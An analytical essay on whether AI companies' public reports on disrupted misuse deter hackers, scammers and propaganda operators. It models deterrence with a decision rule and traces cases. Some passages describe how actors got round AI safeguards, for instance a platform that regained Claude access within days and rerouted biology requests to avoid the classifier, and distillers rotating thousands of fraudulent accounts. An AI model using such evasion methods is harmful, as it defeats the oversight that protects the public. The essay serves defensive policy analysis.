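# Do AI Companies' Public Reports on Disrupted Misuse Deter It?

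## What the reports contain and what it would mean for them to deter

Companies that sell access to AI models close the accounts of people who use them to hack, defraud or deceive. Some of these companies also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped on their own services. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft released their first in February 2024. Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in 2025. A report usually describes a few cases, including who seems to have run the accounts, what they asked the model for, where the results appeared and whether anyone paid attention to them.

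Officials, journalists and security staff at other firms read these reports. Banned users and people considering similar misuse can read them too. Deterrence would mean that some of these people then behave differently, beyond what losing an account forces on them. Whether that happens is a separate question from whether bans work, and is harder to answer.

### From detection to publication

On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic divides its work on misuse into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Sharing can mean a confidential tip to another company or a report that anyone can read. These could affect an operator very differently, so it is better to count them as separate steps, making seven in total.

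Detection starts from automated tools, enforcement staff, material on the open internet or a tip from outside. Microsoft explained in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that, in the earliest cases, its analysts gathered traces from the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed them to OpenAI, which could look for misuse on its own platform. A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation of a Cambodian scam ring that OpenAI described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Investigators then have to work out what the user intended, which is often unclear from the prompts alone because honest people also translate texts, modify code and build websites. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls in this grey zone.

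The next element is attribution, a judgement, stated with some level of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows". How specific the attribution is can vary within a single report. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI judged that one group of accounts probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It judged that the other group was likely of Chinese origin but could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

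The company then bans the actor by closing the accounts it used, and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that flag or block suspicious requests. Companies also share information privately. Microsoft promised in 2024 to notify other AI providers whenever it saw a hostile group using their services. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

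A company can ban users, improve its classifiers and give files to the police without publishing a report, and the banned users will still find their accounts closed. So when an operator disappears after a report comes out, the report may have had nothing to do with it. The effect of publication is the difference between what the operator did and what the same operator would have done after an unpublicized ban, and no one can observe both.

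Publication does add something to a ban, though. Exposure means making an operation public, whether or not anyone names the people behind it. It reaches people a ban does not, such as funders, rivals, would-be imitators and sometimes the operation's own staff. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, relayed OpenAI's finding that researchers in Latin America had worked in good faith for a Russian front. Closing a ChatGPT account in Russia would not alert those researchers, but a public report might.

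### How the practice grew

Social media companies published such reports well before AI companies did. Their reports covered influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counted 147 such operations that Facebook and Twitter announced they had taken down between 2018 and 2020. For a time, Facebook issued monthly round-ups. Its *May 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* described the removal of two networks from Russia, Sudan and Pakistan. Facebook expected influence operations to adapt rather than give up, writing that they "will keep evolving in response to our enforcement".

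The first AI disclosures, on 14 February 2024, concerned hackers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for open-source research, translation and basic coding. Microsoft published longer profiles of the same groups that day and said it had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored. In May, OpenAI described five influence operations in a separate report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and said it was publishing "as other tech companies do". By October, when it published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI had counted more than 20 operations and networks that year.

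In February 2026, OpenAI published another collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covered romance scams and four covert influence operations. Since June the company has favoured narrower, more frequent reports. These covered the Chinese accounts that month, the Cambodian scam ring in July, a Russian campaign in August (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026), and a Russian and an Iranian operation in October (*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*).

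Anthropic's reports are less frequent and longer. It published reports in March, August and November 2025, then none until September 2026. That report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered nine months of activity in seven areas, including hacking, scams, biological misuse and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

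Google's reports have become roughly quarterly. Google published the first in January 2025, followed by Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) in November and further issues in February, May, September and November 2026. Google's analysts draw on the casework of Mandiant, its incident-response business, as well as on Gemini, so the reports also describe misuse of other companies' tools, where Google has no power to ban anyone.

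Microsoft has gone further than the others in combining publicity with lawsuits. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of tools for getting round the guardrails of AI services. Its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes a similar approach to cybercrime more broadly, with a case under RICO, the US racketeering law, and the disruption of more than 200 servers that criminals used to control infected machines.

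Not every AI company publishes reports on misuse. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which runs to late 2025, xAI had no public misuse report, and Meta reported regularly on its social platforms but not on its AI models. For three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the Institute listed a legal duty to report user misuse to the authorities but no public reports, a clear case of reporting without public exposure.

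### What a reader learns about an operation

Companies that publish reports differ a good deal in how far they identify those responsible. OpenAI tends to use nicknames. It called one operation Bad Grammar and another Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy, because the Israeli company behind it was called STOIC. It also named the company, while noting that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". Anthropic assigns numbers, such as GTG-20006, but in that case it also published an operator's online handle and tied the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that others had already written about. Microsoft's court filings go furthest and give legal names. Operators who see their own names receive a different message from those who see only a nickname, even if both groups count as exposed.

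Some reports also include indicators, which are technical traces such as web domains, network addresses or file signatures that others can use to recognise an operation. OpenAI listed two web domains in its May 2024 announcement and sent more detailed indicators privately to other companies. Anthropic's September 2026 report names malware families and has sections for indicators of compromise.

Measures of harm also vary. For hacking, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much faster, more widely or more deeply an actor could work with AI than without it. For influence operations, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) so that researchers could compare operations as they found them, using only what anyone can observe.

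| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press |
| 5 | Amplified by celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

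Most of the operations with a published score were rated near the bottom of the scale. None of the five in May 2024 rose above Category 2, and OpenAI put the Chinese activity of June 2026 in Category 1. The exception is the Russian operation of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5 and had not disrupted an operation at that level before.

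The scale measures spread, so it has a known weakness in assessing operations that don't need to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes a 2025 request by Anthropic for new ways to assess operations "centered around relationship building and community integration", where a fake persona slowly earns the trust of a small group. A more basic limitation for studying deterrence, though not a design flaw, is that the scale describes an operation's audience rather than its operators. A campaign that reached nobody may still have pleased whoever paid for it, and a score of 1 doesn't show whether its operators were discouraged by reading about themselves.

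### What the companies say publication is for

Companies hardly mention deterrence among their reasons for publishing these reports. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services" and hoped to "help other developers recognize similar patterns on their own platforms". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives a similar reason, that industry and society should be "better placed to identify and avoid such threats". These aims are defensive, and the reports are intended for potential victims and other defenders.

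OpenAI came a little closer to claiming deterrence in February 2024, when it wrote that by sharing and collaborating "we make it harder for malicious actors to remain undetected". A higher chance of getting caught could deter people, but OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. Microsoft made the plainest claim of deterrence by any of the four companies when it said that one purpose of naming the four developers in 2025 was "to deter others intent on weaponizing our AI technology". That claim concerns a lawsuit with named defendants and a threat of criminal referral, a much stronger measure than a blog post about closed accounts. Even so, the early reaction was mixed. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that after Microsoft took down the group's website and released details in court documents, some members published personal information about the company's lawyers, while others started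 revealing one another's identities or contacted the lawyers to shift the blame.

So a report that deters nobody can still be worth writing. OpenAI credited its first influence-operation cases partly to years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers, which is direct evidence that publication helps later investigators. Most publishers never made deterrence a goal, so it would be unfair to call their reports a failure for not achieving it. The effect on operators still matters to a company deciding how much to publish, because it could be negative.

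### Three ways an actor can respond

Deterrence means that an actor misuses AI less because it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. For example, a marketing firm that runs fake accounts for political clients would be deterred if it read that OpenAI had named STOIC and turned down a covert contract for fear of being named in the next report. If the firm stopped because the election was over, or because it couldn't get a new account to work, that would not be deterrence.

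Displacement means that an actor carries on with a different model, account, service or method. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the company had banned a new set of the operation's accounts. The operators had also been making videos with other companies' AI tools. An actor can go further and switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot ban users. To the company that banned the actor, one who has moved elsewhere looks much the same as one who has quit.

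Emboldening means that exposure makes an actor, its funder or an imitator more willing to act. Suppose a contractor finds its campaign in a threat report, sends the press coverage to its client as proof that the campaign alarmed the Americans, and gets a larger budget for the following year. The same report might scare off a smaller competitor, so its average effect across all actors could be near zero even though it affected both.

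### Who the actors are

The people in these reports have little in common except that they broke the terms of service. Some are state hackers, such as Forest Blizzard, one of the five groups from February 2024, which is linked to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. Others run influence operations and may be state staff or contractors. OpenAI has described both an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement and the commercial team with provincial clients, who presumably have different bosses expecting different results.

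Criminals who want money also differ in their methods. Extortion and malware crews break into systems and steal data. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victims pay. Scam centres, like the one in Cambodia, deceive people through individual conversations, switching between romance, investment and gambling stories. Other actors include hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, and lone individuals with various motives. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign against multiple victims using stolen API keys, credentials that let software use a model and bill the key's owner.

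The remaining type of actor is the identifiable company. Anthropic lists commercial spyware vendors among the actors it disrupted, and Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private firms around the world to extract the workings of its models. Such a company has a registered name, customers and perhaps a bank that monitors the news.

The types overlap. STOIC was both an influence operator and an identifiable company, and OpenAI judged that Stop News looked like the work of a marketing firm. The types may also be getting harder to tell apart. Anthropic's investigators wrote in September 2026 that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, since one person with AI agents can now sustain the sort of campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A company may therefore have to decide what to publish about an actor before it knows whether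 the actor is an intelligence service or one person with a stolen key.

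## What deterrence theory predicts for each type of actor

An intelligence service and a person with a stolen key stand to lose different things when a company writes about them. Research on deterrence helps predict which of them publicity should discourage. Most of that research concerns street crime or war, so it applies to AI services only by analogy. Criminologists also still disagree about the theory itself, and *Deterrence* (Mears and Stafford, 2026) calls for a "reckoning" with it. The theory still makes predictions specific enough to be tested and proven wrong.

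### Getting caught matters more than the penalty

Since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century, theorists have described a threatened punishment by its certainty, severity and speed. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks certainty as the most important, then speed, then severity. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which restates his 2013 review of the field, also puts certainty well ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure that speed deters, since someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner. He also limits the claim about certainty to the chance of being caught, because nearly all the evidence concerns that rather than what the courts do afterwards.

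The studies Nagin trusts most suggest that harsher punishment deters little additional crime. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida offended about as much after turning 18, when adult penalties begin, as before. California's three-strikes law had somewhat more effect. People who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence were arrested about 20% less often than a comparable group.

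Yet in a randomized trial, the threat of even a short jail term was enough to make people pay overdue court fines. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin says the name is a reminder that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant. An AI company could catch every scammer on its service and deter none of them if a new account is cheap and easy to get.

Nagin also gives a reason why publicity might deter people without a legal penalty. An arrest can damage their standing with friends, family and employers whatever sentence follows, and these informal consequences may far outweigh the formal ones. An AI company cannot fine or imprison anyone, so exposure has to work mostly through informal consequences, which affect people who have a reputation to lose under the name the company publishes.

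Nagin finds good evidence that police deter crime by being visibly present, as "sentinels", and much less evidence that they deter it by catching offenders afterwards. This is less encouraging for publishers of threat reports, which describe investigations that have already ended. The closest equivalent to a sentinel on an AI service is probably a classifier that blocks a request as the user makes it. But even sentinels may do little to deter deception. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less.

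### Punishment and denial

Criminologists mostly study deterrence by punishment, which penalizes an act after it happens. Scholars of conflict also study deterrence by denial, which makes an act look less likely to succeed or more trouble than it is worth. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that punishment usually requires some idea of who was responsible, but denial does not.

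A ban works mainly by denial. The company can close an account without knowing who opened it, and the only punishment is having to replace the account. Publication works more by punishment, but it can also deny. Nye notes that when a victim discloses an anonymous attacker's code, others can patch the flaw it exploits, which may make an expensive weapon useless. Publishing the indicators of a hacking operation can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, even if nobody knows who the hackers are.

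Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, argue that denial suits cyberspace better than punishment does. Their idea of denial includes operations against attackers' own activity as well as better defences. But denial by one defender can divert attackers to other targets. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car, which makes thieves more likely to turn to an easier target. Similarly, a banned AI user may switch to another company's model.

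### Doing less, or hiding better

Offenders who feel threatened can offend less often or more carefully instead of stopping. In 1975 the criminologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term "restrictive deterrence" for offenders who cut back on a type of crime to reduce the risk of punishment. Bruce Jacobs, who studied drug dealers, later widened it to include those who offend as often but get better at evasion. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (Guan and Lo, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found many examples of such evasion. Dealers disguised a sale as a handshake, kept fixed opening hours to avoid trading at conspicuous times, or moved when patrols increased. Some sold cannabis rather than heroin because they expected a lighter penalty.

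A propaganda team using an AI service could similarly send fewer prompts, which would be partial deterrence. Or it could use the service only for innocent-looking translation and write the incriminating parts with an open-weight model, which would be displacement.

Evading enforcement can also make offenders more confident. Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler (2016), in *Advancing restrictive deterrence*, concluded from interview-based research that offenders become "emboldened" by adaptations that seem to work, which partly offsets the gains from deterrence. An operator who gets past a round of bans by changing tactics may come to see the service as easier to fool.

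### A decision rule

The usual economic model of crime goes back to Gary Becker in 1968. In the version set out in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2003), a person offends if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of arrest they perceive. That perceived chance may be far from the true one.

Misuse of an AI service needs a slightly longer rule, because the actor can switch tools and because a ban and exposure are separate costs. An actor keeps using a service while

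B − qL − eR > 0

where, for each week of use:

- B is the gain from this service over the actor's next-best tool
- q is the chance of a ban, as the actor sees it
- L is the cost of a ban, including a new account and the lost time
- e is the chance of exposure
- R is the loss from exposure

B is measured relative to the next-best tool, so the other terms should be too. If a social media platform would have exposed the operation anyway, e includes only the extra risk from using this AI service.

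Publication affects only e, R and the actor's belief about q. A company that bans accounts without publicizing it can raise q or L by detecting misuse sooner or making it harder to open accounts, but it has little effect on e or R.

When the total falls below zero, the actor leaves the service, but it gives up the activity only if the next-best tool isn't worth using either. If B is small, the actor loses little by switching. Suppose a service is worth only $10 a week more to a scammer than a free open-weight model, and bans cost the scammer an average of $12 a week. The scammer will switch to the open-weight model and go on defrauding people at nearly the same rate.

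The rule leaves out many influences, such as ideology, fear and habit. Lochner's version also leaves out that people may offend partly to learn how likely they are to get caught. That omission may matter more for AI services than for burglary, because people can easily test a company's defences with a disposable account.

### Three actors, with invented numbers

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the same rule can give opposite answers.

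Suppose B is $500 a week for a scammer, q is 0.3 and L is $40. The scammer works under false names and has no public reputation, so R is zero and publicity makes no difference. The expected cost of bans is 0.3 × $40, or $12, which leaves a net gain of $488, so the scammer continues. Better detection alone would not change this, because even a certain ban every week would leave $460. With q at 0.3, each ban would have to cost more than about $1,670 before the scammer left.

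A propaganda contractor might have the same B of $500 but no ban cost, because the client pays for new accounts. Its R might be −$10,000, a negative loss, because exposure helps it win its next contract. If the chance of exposure is 0.1 a week, exposure adds $1,000 a week and raises the net gain to $1,500. The contractor would stay with this service even if a rival tool whose maker publishes no threat reports were worth up to $1,000 a week more for the work itself.

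The last actor is a company with a registered name and ordinary customers. It also gains $500 a week and has a 0.1 chance of exposure, but exposure would cost it $1 million in lost business. It expects to lose $100,000 a week, so it stops. Any chance of exposure above 1 in 2,000 would be enough to stop it. If the company could do the same work on a private copy of an open-weight model, however, it might move there instead of stopping, unless it feared that someone else would expose it.

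### When exposure is worth money

The contractor's R is negative because a public report can help it prove its worth to a client who cannot see the results. A ministry that hires a firm to shift opinion abroad can count the posts, but it cannot easily tell whether they changed anyone's mind, and it knows that the firm has an incentive to exaggerate. A foreign AI company's report that the campaign existed and that the other side noticed it is more convincing than the firm's own account, because the AI company has no wish to help the firm.

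It may suit the contractor particularly well if the AI company gives the campaign a nickname. The client will still recognize its own campaign and credit the contractor, but banks, prosecutors and other customers may not recognize it, in which case the contractor faces little of the risk.

But the argument depends on what the client wants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a client impressed by the exposure adds $40,000 to the next contract, while a client annoyed by it cancels work worth $20,000. If the two reactions are equally likely, the contractor gains $10,000 on average, the figure used above. If the client has only a one in four chance of being impressed and is otherwise annoyed, the contractor loses $5,000 on average. With a 0.1 chance of exposure, the expected loss is $500, which cancels the $500 gain from using the service. A client who was paying for secrecy has good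 reason to be annoyed, and a report that the campaign reached almost nobody gives any client a reason to cut the budget.

Different parts of a client may also react differently to a report. Nye observes that parts of a complex organisation often see the same costs and benefits very differently, citing Iran's Revolutionary Guards and foreign ministry. A report might embarrass a client's diplomats but please the office that signs the contract. Nye wasn't writing about contractors, however, and the paymaster argument is an inference from incentives, not a finding. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, allow a partial check of that argument.

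### What readers learn about their chances

Publicity can also make people think they are less likely to get caught. Pickett, Loughran and Bushway (2016), in *Consequences of legal risk communication for sanction perception updating and white-collar criminality*, told about a third of 878 American adults the true arrest rates for several crimes, such as 26 in 100 for fraud. They then asked everyone to estimate the chance of getting caught in three imagined situations. Those who had not seen the figures estimated 51% for insider trading, 62% for tax fraud and 47% for insurance fraud. Seeing the figures lowered the estimates by 5 to 11 percentage points.

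People who saw less risk were more willing to offend, so the information seems to have raised willingness indirectly. But the researchers found no significant difference in overall willingness between the two groups, and they measured intentions rather than crimes. The experiment is good evidence that accurate information can lower perceived risk, but rather weak evidence that it causes more offending. Pickett and colleagues concluded that such information may deter people who underestimate the risk and encourage those who overestimate it.

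Threat reports rarely give a detection rate, but some give dates from which an operator can estimate one. Suppose an operator thinks a service catches 30% of abusive accounts each week, so that an account lasts a little over three weeks on average. The operator then reads that a similar operation ran for 33 weeks. If that is typical, the weekly chance of being caught is only about 3%, and perhaps lower, since operations that nobody caught don't appear in reports.

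For the scammer above, this would reduce the expected cost of bans from $12 to about $1.20, which would not change the scammer's decision. It could matter much more to an operator with carefully built accounts worth $5,000. If B is $500 and there is no risk of exposure, that operator would expect to lose $1,000 a week at the higher estimate and to gain $350 at the lower one. So the report could bring in someone who had stayed away. A report that the company stopped an operation within days could have the opposite effect.

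Some evidence suggests that both effects are small. In surveys of young American men, Lochner found that their estimates of their chance of arrest barely changed when strangers were arrested. Their own experience mattered more. They lowered their estimates after offending without being arrested and raised them after an arrest. Even personal experience may change beliefs only slightly. In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) estimated that an arrest raised the perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3%. According to *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026), that increase fades over time. A ban should therefore change its target's beliefs more than a report changes other readers' beliefs, but neither change is likely to last without reinforcement.

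### Predictions for each type of actor

Identifiable companies should be the easiest to deter by publication. Pickett and colleagues cite a review which found that the perceived certainty of punishment had its largest deterrent effect on white-collar offences. They also cite research in which going from no perceived risk of prosecution to some risk reduced tax evasion, but further increases in risk did not. If companies respond similarly, the first credible case of an AI company publicly naming a client may produce most of the deterrent effect.

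State hackers are harder to classify. Their salaries probably don't depend on publicity, and their employer protects them from most legal consequences at home. They lose tools and time when they are exposed. Exposure may also damage their government's foreign relations, but Nye's account of economic interdependence suggests that the harm varies by country, since China has much more to lose from damaged relations than North Korea. For hacktivists, the sign of R may depend on which name the report uses. They could welcome publicity for an online handle, but publishing a legal name could lead to an arrest.

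Each prediction below compares an actor with a similar one whom a company banned quietly.

| Actor | Likely loss from exposure (R) | Predicted effect of publication | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam centres | Close to zero | Almost none; they open new accounts or switch tools | Scammers stay away longer after publicized bans |
| Extortion and malware crews | The cost of replacing exposed tools; much higher for members whose legal names appear | They change tools and hide better; some named members stop | Crews keep using exposed tools, or unnamed members quit |
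| State hackers | Lost tools and time, plus a diplomatic cost that varies by country | They change methods and keep the same mission | Governments call off operations after exposure |
| Propaganda contractors | Negative if the client values notoriety; positive if it values secrecy | They carry on or expand, especially under a nickname | Clients cut budgets or drop exposed contractors |
| Hacktivists and lone individuals | Negative for a handle, high for a legal name | Publicity encourages those known by a handle and deters those named | Exposed handles go quiet, or named people carry on |
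| Identifiable companies | High if the report names them, low otherwise | Named companies stop, and similar firms become more careful | Named companies keep their customers and continue |

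## What banned actors did next

No company has published a comparison that would properly test those predictions. The only evidence is scattered cases in which someone tracked an actor after a ban, a refusal or a report. Some actors returned to the same service, and others continued with different tools. Hardly any are known to have stopped, partly because actors who stop leave little evidence of it.

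Dates help to separate the effect of a ban from the effect of publicity. If a banned actor resumed its activity before the company published its report, the report cannot have influenced that decision.

| Actor | What the company did first | When it published | Next known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, a Russian influence operation | OpenAI banned its accounts in 2024 | October 2024 | AI-made videos by January 2025; new ChatGPT accounts by October 2025 |
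| A2Z, an influence operation | OpenAI banned its accounts in 2024 | 2024 | A linked operation on Claude, which Anthropic exposed in 2025 |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign in October 2025 | February 2026 | The campaign was running by the end of October 2025 |
| A platform giving scientists covert access to Claude | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | September 2026 | Back on Claude within days |
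| The International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | OpenAI banned the promoters' accounts in 2026 | August 2026 | Website still publishing about a week later |

The Chinese campaign and the scientists' platform both continued before the reports about them were published, so those two cases only show how the actors responded to refusals and bans. In the other three cases, the ban and the report came close together, and only the details of what the actor changed can help separate the effect of the ban from that of the report.

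### Returning with new accounts

OpenAI found the Stop News operators on new accounts in 2025, and its description of their return is the best evidence in these cases of how exposure affects a propaganda contractor. The operators kept the names of their fake news outlets, even though the October 2024 report had let anyone look them up. That exposure should have hurt them more than losing their ChatGPT accounts. They used the new accounts to write for websites posing as the same African and British outlets and, on rare occasions, to produce advertisements for the main one, Newstop Africa. Perhaps they assumed that few people reading French-language news about Africa would see an OpenAI report.

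The Stop News operators hedged a little by posting some of their videos on YouTube and TikTok channels that did not carry the brand. By January 2025, three months after the exposure, an AI-generated newsreader was praising Russia on TikTok. OpenAI did not think its models had made the newsreader, so the operators had another supplier by then and may have had one all along.

Of the changes the operators made, their reduced use of AI-generated images looks most like an effect of publicity. The original operation had used such images unusually heavily, but the new accounts made few. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that their use had "fallen drastically" after the reports by OpenAI and Meta. The ban does not fully explain this, because the operators had regained access to a service that could make images and rarely used it for that. They may have decided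 that a recognisable style of picture was giving them away. But they were also moving into short videos at the time, which may have suited TikTok better.

OpenAI's first report may have helped the marketing firm. It put the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because of apparent partnerships with British websites. Later research indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert their articles into those sites. OpenAI then lowered its assessment. For some months before that, the firm could have shown its client OpenAI's overestimate of its reach, although there is no sign that it did.

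A ban without publicity also failed to keep its target away for long. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application involving gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that hid its users' location by sending traffic through the United States. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and other AI companies. It published nothing about the case until September.

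The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator also changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. One test of the new version failed if a request that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. The same actor therefore returned to Claude for some tasks and moved to other models for others. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, so they are a poor comparison for a propaganda firm. But the case shows that a determined customer can return almost at once, even when no report has encouraged or provoked it.

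The case of an operator in Bangladesh who went through 29 Claude accounts is weaker evidence that banned actors return. The operator produced fake news for supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and rotated accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Anthropic did not report 29 separate bans, so the figure mainly shows that accounts were easy to get. The operator's program generated at least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15, or about 100 batches, an average of three or four per account. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection for it, but has not reported a return.

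The same case shows why activity after a ban can mislead. A second program queued finished videos on YouTube, sometimes months ahead. New videos could have kept appearing long after the operator lost access to Claude, even if the operator had given up that day.

Companies that train their own models on Claude's outputs replaced accounts on a far larger scale. Anthropic first disclosed this practice, which it calls illicit distillation, in February 2026, and later disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. Identifiable companies should be the easiest actors to deter under the decision rule, so their persistence is evidence against the rule, or at least against the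 idea that a public warning to an industry is enough. Perhaps these companies expected to lose little from exposure because their main customers would not mind. The gain was also unusually large because the models they improve are the products they sell.

Scam centres behaved more as predicted. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some details changed. After WhatsApp closed the fake investment groups of one operation, probably in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups, and continued the conversation. At a centre that was probably in Myanmar, some workers asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. They were evidently thinking about punishment, but AI companies cannot impose criminal penalties.

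### The Burke Institute after its exposure

The International Burke Institute is a useful case because outsiders kept looking at it after OpenAI published its findings on 25 August 2026. The institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very probably in Russia, that had used ChatGPT to promote it. OpenAI also checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong author.

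Fortune (2026) reported that the institute "doubled down" and issued a statement rejecting the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank. The Jerusalem Post carried the institute's claim that it "publishes original research and analytical materials". Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that, about a week after the exposure, the website was still live, adding content, and listing UNICEF as a partner, although UNICEF had denied this.

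On 14 September, 20 days after the report, International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026) presented the index as a serious attempt to measure how freely a state can act, and linked to the institute's site. The article was labelled "Contributor Content", so it is unclear who arranged it. It could be the operators' work, a paid placement, or an article by someone who did not know about the report.

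The website's survival is little evidence about the ban's effect, because ChatGPT had supplied social media posts and the site did not depend on them. It is better evidence about the effect of publication. Exposure gave the people behind the institute a good reason to abandon a compromised name, and about a week later they were still using it. But a week is a short time, and keeping a website online costs little while its owners decide what to do. The same people also may not have run everything. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Someone who had joined in good faith might defend the institute sincerely.

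Publication did make the operation harder to run in other ways. Fortune contacted one of the listed authors, who had not known the site was using her name. Brandt, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the Council's current and former experts on the roster, none of whom had heard of the institute. People who learn that their names are being used can demand that they be removed or warn colleagues. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, but a private tip could have led to the same action. The operation's Telegram channels, which typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, reached a larger audience than the website, but Brandt checked only the website.

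### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

The fullest description of an actor managing without an AI service concerns an individual whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. This user mostly used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and against foreign governments.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for something else. Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and the user wanted help planning a campaign to discredit her. The draft plan had six parts:

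- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, with complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
- using fake accounts and local internet users to stir up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

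ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped responding. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which was by then under way. The report followed most of the draft plan but left out Inner Mongolia, and it claimed that the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI's investigators could check some of this because the report named the campaign's hashtags. One of them, roughly "right-wing symbiont", had appeared from late October on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farmers. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions, which suggests that the same operators had corrected their wording.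 None of this content appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

Almost nobody engaged with the campaign. No video that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views by late November. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Even so, the operators were still posting weeks later.

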